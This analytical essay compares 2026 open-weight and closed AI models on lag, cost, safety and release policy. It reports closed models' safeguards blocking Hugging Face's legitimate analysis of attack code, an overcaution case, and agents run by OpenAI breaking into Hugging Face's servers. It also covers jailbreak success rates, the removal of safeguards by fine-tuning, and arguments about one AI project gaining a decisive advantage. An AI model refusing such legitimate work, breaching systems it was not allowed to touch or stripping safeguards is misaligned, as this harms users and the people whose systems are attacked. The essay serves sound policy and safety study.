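Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cyber skills (CAISI, 2026), then assessed GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on hacking tasks alone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives an industry estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

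| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
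| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

All of these are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues put the lag at under a year.

Mozilla's figure comes from data collected by METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Mozilla estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. If the task length doubled every four months instead, the lag would be 3.2 months.

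CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90% chance.

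### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro looks about as good as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it looks like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap between V4 Pro and closed models also varies across CAISI's tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78.

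Developers can fit a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or because the benchmark's questions end up in the training data. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate of the gap gives roughly CAISI's estimate of eight months.

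Private tests can also underrate open-weight models, because testers often rent them from outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly will lower its score. CAISI guarded against this by running its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

The safeguards on closed models can also make the gap look smaller. When Moonshot AI tested Claude Fable 5 on a long programming benchmark, 35 per cent of the tasks triggered a fallback, meaning that the system didn't let Fable 5 handle the request normally. Fable 5 scored 35 and Kimi K3 scored 42. Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's result. The scores are therefore a poor measure of the two models' capabilities, though they fairly compare what customers get.

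Lags also vary by skill. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On AISI's longer tests, which include a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them. Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

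It is less clear whether the gap is growing. AISI's tests show it narrowing, to 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, but Brand and Lambert note that CAISI found it widening. Both may be right, because CAISI compares American with Chinese models across five fields, while AISI compares open with closed models in one. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but changing its rule for when a model has caught up shifts the estimate by more than that.

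Estimates of the gap also change with each major release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had beaten the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. Until then, Americans had taken comfort in estimates that they led by 6 to 12 months. But Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found K3 ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested K3 jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest frontier models.

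These lags don't show how long open-weight models will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, at 51 points on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know when an open-weight model would reach that score.

Every estimate also measures the lag from a closed model's public release. Epoch points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, competition or commerce. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after the launch is seven months behind the company. A reasonable summary for 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale by four to eight months. The higher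 figures are more credible because they come from tests that developers had less chance to practise for. The lag behind leading companies' unreleased models is longer by an unknown amount.

### How the followers keep up

Developers of open-weight models learn a lot from each other's publications. Moonshot released a detailed technical report with Kimi K3, along with some of the software it used for training. In 24 of its 93 layers, K3 uses a version of a memory-saving technique that a competitor, DeepSeek, introduced with its V2 model in 2024. This fits well with Hanson's expectation that developers would settle on common designs and improve on each other's work.

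Followers also need less computing power than the leaders did. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released the previous August. By these estimates, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is two or three times too high, Moonshot still used much less computation.

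Part of the saving may come from distillation, which companies openly use on their own models. Meta, for example, trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Distilling a competitor's models is more contentious. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against the practice.

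Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. That is plausible because a student model learns only from the answers its teacher gives, and closed models decline many requests for exploits. In Moonshot's own coding test, 10 of the 80 tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards. But K3 might also be weak at writing exploits because Moonshot put less effort into it.

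Distillation requires access to a better model to copy. It can shorten the lag but not remove it, and it would become harder if the leading companies stopped selling their best models to the public.

The companies that trail the frontier still spend heavily, and neither Z.ai nor Meta resembles the small team or lone hacker of the older AI risk literature. Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026, and CAISI put its market value at about $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Meta, which had more money than any of the Chinese start-ups, spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI in 2025 while rebuilding its laboratories.

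### Who can train a model and who can run one

Very few companies can train a frontier model. In Epoch's data for May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had closed models that scored higher than any open-weight model.

Slightly more companies train open-weight models close behind them. Six companies, all Chinese except OpenAI, account for the releases on Lambert's timeline since the start of 2025. Meta's return brings the total to seven. CAISI had already noticed in November 2025 that the number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier was growing.

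The number of people who can run a copy is far larger, but for the biggest models it is smaller than the word "downloadable" suggests. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up four bits, or half a byte, each. That makes

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

before counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.13 terabytes in total, so the weights don't fit. The one server that the computer maker Dell lists as suitable for K3 uses newer Nvidia B300 chips. Eight of those hold about 2.3 terabytes.

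K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of it is divided into 896 blocks, of which it uses 16 at a time. This takes about a twenty-seventh of the computation that using every parameter would. It saves little memory, because the next token may need different blocks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to many users, according to i-SCOOP.

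A criminal working at home is therefore unlikely to own the hardware for K3, but a university, a medium-sized company or a government agency could buy it. Smaller models need less memory. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, would take up 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and that the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch calculated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

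Most users don't need their own hardware, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the token. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developer's prices and about $85 with Opus 4.6, though Opus got further. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reported that open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. A host can refuse a customer, as OpenAI can, but the customer can move to another host that runs the same weights.

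### Why companies give models away

Bostrom's example of a firm that gives away software to sell consulting fits several of these companies. Lambert uses the business phrase "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of what people use with your product so that they buy more of it. Nvidia sells chips, and every open-weight model gives someone other than the big laboratories a reason to buy them. It releases its own Nemotron models, and in September 2026 it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all profit when customers need somewhere to run a model, were among more than 70 companies that signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

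Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API, so releasing the weights for free also advertises a paid service. Its licence protects that business. Lambert notes that a company selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue, and that Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek and Alibaba set no such condition for the open-weight models Lambert lists.

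Bostrom also expected openness to help with recruitment. There is less evidence for this, though Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, says open work offered him a distinctive career before he was an insider in the field.

National rivalry gives companies political support for releasing weights. Two days after Moonshot announced K3, the Beijing Municipal Government promoted it in English in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). This shows official approval, but doesn't show that anyone in government asked for the release. In the United States, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that American open-weight models should be the best in the world and asked the federal government to remove obstacles to building them.

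In the same essay, Zuckerberg worried that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's computing power could become more powerful than everyone else combined (quoted in Latent Space, 2026). He offered open weights as protection against this concentration of power, much as Musk had in 2015. Nolan suggests a different motive, that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

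The releases partly support Nolan's reading. Companies tend to keep a model closed when it is among the best and publish weights when they are behind or have a better model in reserve. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch's index. Alibaba published many Qwen models but kept the larger Qwen3-Max on its own servers. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it scored within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and promised to open its successor four months later. Moonshot is the main exception, since it released its most capable model, but it also trailed two American competitors.

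## Whether the releases bear out the early warnings

Today's worry about open weights goes further than most of the early warnings because it alleges reckless diffusion. It holds that developers publish weights although they know the risks, that the safeguards don't survive publication, that the published capability does serious harm, and that closer competition makes it harder for anyone to pause. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a model could lose all its safeguards and still be too weak to hurt anyone, and a careful developer could publish a model that later proves dangerous.

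### When an open release is reckless

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Publishing weights isn't reckless in itself, even when it carries some risk, since most useful technologies do. Özcan and colleagues propose that the openness of a release should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not on ideology or commercial pressure. One way to apply their proposal is to ask whether a developer looked for the danger and acted on what it found.

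OpenAI did assess gpt-oss's resistance to tampering before releasing it in August 2025, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes. On a test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting that a biological weapons project would need, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI went ahead with the release after concluding that it could add new biological risk.

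OpenAI published weights despite a known risk, but it had measured the risk first. Two models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, had done about as well, which gave OpenAI a reason for the release, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

If "demonstrated safety" meant certainty, no company could release a leading model in any form. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. "Demonstrated safety" therefore has to mean something weaker, such as that a serious search for danger found little.

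Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is harder to defend. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI, which tests models for the American government, was less critical. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but that it might withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models.

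Refusals matter less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone with a copy can remove them. They still stop people who lack the skill to remove them or don't take the trouble, and they protect the version that the developer runs on its own servers. An open-weight model that refuses nothing is therefore better evidence that its developer took little care than that the world has lost much protection.

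Openness alone doesn't explain the difference. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives models higher scores for responding more safely to altered test prompts and for behaving more safely as agents.

| Model | Weights | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.5 | 65.9 |
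| GLM-5 | Open | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 79.7 | 58.0 |

OpenAI's open-weight model scores level with its much newer closed one, while Z.ai's scores fell between February and June. The scores cover the models as their developers released them, not how the open-weight models would behave after tampering. Still, they show that a developer can publish weights and take care over safety.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned on 14 August that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. The delay shows that Z.ai had some concern about the risk.

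Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so their judgement that GLM-5.3 has no "meaningful safeguards" needs confirmation from someone with less at stake, though the percentages are specific enough for others to check.

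Z.ai knew of a serious risk, spent two weeks on it, and then published a model that simple attacks could defeat. That comes closer to recklessness than anything OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai also can't easily plead ignorance, because three of its staff helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should react to worrying test results sooner than developers of closed ones, since they can't add controls later. Still, Z.ai delayed the release to test the model, which sets it apart from the developer in the old arguments who cares only about finishing first.

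### Safeguards after the download

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone switch to it.

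People get round the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts, but the developer can then block the trick for everyone at once. With open weights, a user can switch off any filter that came with the model and retrain the model itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can therefore only hope to make the work burdensome.

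The difficulty of removing a model's safeguards may protect the public only until one person does it and shares the result. Tse and colleagues point out that other people can then use the altered model without any special skill. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for models that no longer refuse requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version.

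A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, for example by removing documents that would help someone make a biological weapon. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training, and fine-tuning can uncover knowledge a model has learned to withhold far more easily than it can teach the model something new. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering substantially reduced what models knew about dangerous biology and made them slower to learn harmful behaviour from a few examples.

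Filtering also takes little computing power. One method used less than 1 per cent of the amount needed to train the model. However, it threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which could leave a model worse at ordinary biology.

The results are mixed, though. OpenAI's researchers studied filtering for gpt-oss and found their version ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to learn from the failures. Hacking may be the hardest case, since most of the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw is also needed to find and fix it.

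Tests before release have a related weakness, because they measure a model that other people will later change. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, multi-step attacks. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never finished the attack. Within about two months, Z.ai had turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability worried the company enough to delay it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did this solely by fine-tuning.

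GLM-5.2's weights were public throughout, so another group with Z.ai's expertise, data and hardware could presumably have done much the same in secret. Because few groups have all three, this is mainly a worry about governments and large organisations. Still, a reassuring test result for an open-weight model describes only what the model can do on the day of release, and a developer should leave some margin for what others will add.

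Early writers were right to be pessimistic about controlling a capable system once it has been released. This is the best-supported part of the claim of reckless diffusion, and it holds about equally well across developers.

### How much one release adds

That safeguards fail doesn't mean that a release does harm. An attacker who could have got the same help from a search engine, a textbook or last year's model gains little from a new one. Analysts therefore ask about marginal risk, a concept that Zhang takes from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues:

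marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Nobody can observe the second term of the subtraction once the weights are out. It has to come from an estimate of what attackers would otherwise have used, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on one. It also depends on the attacker. A trained virologist with a laboratory may learn nothing from a model that would save a beginner months, and the beginner may lack the equipment to use what they learn. Zhang proposes that developers state beforehand which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money, organisation and time. Few developers currently do so consistently, which makes their results hard to compare.

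The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the test in use. Beam's developer assessed whether the model could help someone make chemical weapons. It found that Beam's knowledge of chemistry was about the same as that of other open-weight models and did not go beyond general, publicly available science. The developer also considered the practical obstacles to misuse and the wide availability of similar capability in its decision.

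This is reasonable for a single release, but it goes wrong when every developer reasons the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success with what is public today, and developers agree to publish nothing that raises the chance by more than 0.5 percentage points. If ten successive models each raise it by 0.4 points, all ten pass, and the attacker's chance reaches 5 per cent. Each developer measured correctly, but against a baseline that earlier releases had already raised.

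OpenAI's case for gpt-oss has this problem to some degree, because it is stronger when R1-0528 and Kimi K2 already exist. The early warnings were about total risk. Joy and Bostrom worried about a world in which a great many people hold a dangerous capability, regardless of how many releases it took to get there. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether to release one model, but a government deciding whether to allow such releases in general needs to compare today's world with one that has no open-weight models near the frontier, and no such world exists to study.

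Hacking is the threat that a released model most plausibly increases. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, because it can build a working attack from start to finish without help. Irregular's results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, suggest some caution about inferring real-world attack ability from benchmark scores. Irregular rated GLM-5.2 broadly similar to Claude Opus 4.6 overall but found it less reliable, and reliability matters a lot in an attack with dozens of steps.

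The evidence on biology is less clear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology on which experts average about 22 per cent. But making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and the help a model gives varies from one stage to the next. The paper calls the added risk "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", in contrast to hacking, where success on a simulated attack rises fairly steadily with a model's general capability. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that the real-world risk remains uncertain, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

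### What people have done with the weights

The clearest documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. People needed the posted weights to modify these models, and developers cannot now withdraw the copies. This harm supports the general warning that some people will use a freely available technology in the worst way they can, though it is very far from the devastation Bostrom had in mind.

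People have also fine-tuned open-weight text models specifically for malicious tasks. The damage those models have done is largely unknown, partly because they can run outside their developers' systems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News observes that the company could discover this partly because Claude runs on its own systems. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer might never have found out. A count of known cases will therefore make closed models look worse, relative to open-weight models, than they are.

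None of this documented misuse amounts to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming warnings, but not much. Suppose open weights had carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in every year since the release of LLaMA in February 2023. The three and a half years since then would have passed quietly with a probability of

0.99^3.5 ≈ 0.97.

Even if the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, which almost everyone would find intolerable, the probability of seeing no catastrophe so far would be about 69 per cent. So an observer who has seen none should become only slightly more confident that the risk is small.

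The calculation also favors the optimists because it treats all those years alike. For most of the period, no available model could have caused a catastrophe, whoever had it. GLM-5.3 had been public for only about a month when Fasano and colleagues assessed it. Attackers may need time to learn to use a new model, and copies of it will remain available while they do. The early warnings were mostly about systems more powerful than any yet released, so the quiet years haven't fully tested them and don't refute them.

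There is even less evidence that open weights have made losing control of an AI more likely, which was Yudkowsky's main fear. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This deserves some scepticism because their group includes Z.ai, though they promise to add the subject if evidence appears. Beam's developer also rated this risk as limited, arguing that people could still audit what the model had done, measure its behaviour before release and intervene when it misbehaved. But a developer can only vouch for intervention on its own servers, since whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to intervene.

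In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in did not require released weights, which fits the older view that a powerful AI can do damage from inside the laboratory that built it, whether or not the laboratory shares its weights.

The aftermath gave supporters of open weights their best example. Hugging Face wanted to analyze the attackers' code, but the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the request as an attempted attack, so the company used open-weight models for part of its investigation. SaferAI had seen the same contrast between safeguarded and open-weight models from the attacker's side. Victims and attackers may need to ask a model very similar questions, so a safeguard strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes stop a victim too.

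One such case shows that open weights can help defenders, even at short notice, when nobody has time to apply to an AI company for special access. It isn't enough to conclude that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

### Pausing with rivals close behind

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 resembles, on a small scale, Bostrom's choice between finishing the safety work and beating rivals, which nobody has yet faced. The model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, it gave access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

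Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers judged that models with similar abilities had arrived, and one of them, GLM-5.3, was free to download. Anthropic was able to hold back despite competition, but competition limited what that could achieve. If defenders had needed a year to find and repair the worst flaws, they would have had five months of relative safety, followed by seven in which attackers could look for the same flaws with a comparable tool.

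It matters a good deal that the follower, Z.ai, published its weights. Keeping GLM-5.3 on its own servers would still have ended Anthropic's monopoly, but Z.ai could have watched for attackers and blocked them, or given defenders access first, as Anthropic did. Once the weights were public, no one could decide who used the capability.

Competition could also make companies less willing to pause at all, but two companies paused in 2026 despite having close rivals. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, although the model was practically tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on one widely used index and Moonshot, its closest open-weight rival, could have benefited from the delay. OpenAI paused some of its training when open-weight rivals were only months behind. Both cases are counterexamples to the strong claim that no company in a close race will pause.

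They are weak counterexamples, since a short pause does a company little harm. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind, so a company that pauses for one month gives up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over them. A six-month pause of the kind Bostrom imagined could erase the lead entirely. Zhang notes that competition and international rivalry discourage any single developer from holding back. Most leading companies have published policies that commit them to extra safeguards if a model proves dangerous enough, but it is unclear whether they would follow those policies under real pressure.

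It is also doubtful that much of that pressure comes from open weights. A leading closed company's nearest competitor is usually another closed company. If OpenAI stopped work for three months, Anthropic and Google would threaten its position long before Z.ai did. Open-weight developers would become the main obstacle to a pause only if all the closed leaders agreed to stop together. The leaders could then pause for roughly as long as the open-weight developers lag behind them without losing first place, or somewhat longer if those developers depend on distilling new closed models. So Bostrom was right that a long pause puts a developer's lead at risk in a close race, but open weights are only one reason the race is close, and probably not the main one among the leading companies.

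### The dispute of 2026

These questions became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. In the July industry letter against prohibition, the signatories conceded that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks". But they argued that open models make AI more transparent, let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and strengthen defence generally. Their central argument was that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

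Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply rejecting the idea that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely".

Like several of the signatories, Anthropic had money at stake, since open-weight models undercut the closed ones it sells. These financial interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, and both have some merit.

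The letter is right that open weights help research. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, say that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Some of that work requires looking inside a model, which a company's API doesn't allow. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about its model. Amodei is also right about enforcement. Researchers may learn from an open-weight model how to build a better safeguard, but they can't make people who download the next one leave it switched on, so the safeguard may end up protecting mainly the users of closed models.

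The letter's argument about defence assumes that attackers will have advanced AI in any case. Sometimes they will, by stealing it or misusing a closed service. But they also get it from published weights, so the signatories help to create a condition that their argument partly relies on. The argument is much stronger for a company deciding whether to publish when its competitors already have than for a government deciding what all companies may do.

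The balance between attack and defence is uncertain. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to cover all of them and can't hand an important system over to an AI tool that makes mistakes. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. But the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing suggest that defenders can do a lot if they start first. The project also weakens the claim that defenders need open weights, since Anthropic gave them a powerful closed model. The claim still has some force, because closed models failed Hugging Face when it needed them.

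A middle course between banning open-weight releases and allowing them all would require case-by-case decisions. Özcan and colleagues favour tiers of access based on a model's assessed risk, and Casper and colleagues suggest that developers try partial access before a full release, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Either approach needs someone who can say that a particular model is too dangerous to publish. British and American government bodies have acknowledged that restricting the release of weights is among the strongest safeguards available, but according to Zhang, they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

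## Whether the releases contradict the expectation of one leading project

Open weights have given critics of the single-project picture a new argument:

1. An AI, or the project that owns it, can take over the world only if it is far ahead of every other AI.
2. Open-weight models match the best closed models within months.
3. So no AI will be far enough ahead to take over.

In 2019 Kokotajlo paraphrased a view he had often heard, that the leading project's rivals would always be only slightly less powerful and would form coalitions against it. The releases since 2023 support the claim that rivals would be only slightly less powerful, and they gave the public, as well as a few rivals, models nearly as capable as the leader's.

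The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the first premise is about a lead in power, while the second is about a lead in months. How much more power a few months' lead gives a project depends on how fast AI is improving.

### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every d months and the follower's lag is L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The same lag can therefore mean very different things.

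| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |
| 2 weeks | about 400 times | about 170,000 times |

The formula requires a measure of capability that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Mozilla used the same relation in reverse to estimate the lag. If the best open-weight model can do a job that takes a skilled person one working day, a closed model with a twofold advantage can do a two-day job, and one with a 400-fold advantage can do a job that takes more than a year and a half.

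Nobody knows how much longer a leader's tasks would have to be before it could overpower everyone else. Kokotajlo looked to history for an answer. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. By 1860, for example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

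The lags measured in 2026, four to eight months, are near the bottom of that range. A four-month lag would equal about 33 years at the old pace if progress were 100 times faster, but only a little over three years if it were 10 times faster, which isn't enough by Kokotajlo's 30-year standard. That standard is a rough guess, because he admitted that he was no historian, and better ships don't by themselves allow a country to occupy the world.

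The critics are probably right that no AI is far enough ahead of the downloadable ones to dominate them while progress continues at roughly its present pace. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected one project to pull away during a takeoff, and no takeoff of the kind they described has happened. The releases so far show how close the followers are before a takeoff, which is relevant to whether one project would pull away during it but doesn't settle the question.

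### Whether the lag would stay the same

The bottom two rows of the table assume that the lag stays constant while progress speeds up at least fourfold. Kokotajlo made much the same assumption in 2019, when he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in a gradual takeoff at 30 per cent or more. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he acknowledged that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

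He compared two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project relies entirely on its own ideas and keeps them private, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader with a constant lag.

Now suppose that the leader discovers only a tenth of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public sources. Kokotajlo likened this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a month, the rival needs three months to reach the leader's present position. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival needs nine days. The leader may discover a few more private ideas in the meantime, but its lead in time still becomes much shorter.

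In the formula, L then falls along with d. If both fall to a tenth, L/d doesn't change, and a leader that was twice as capable before the acceleration is still only twice as capable. Kokotajlo concluded that his revised argument was nearly the opposite of the original, at least for a takeoff spread across many projects.

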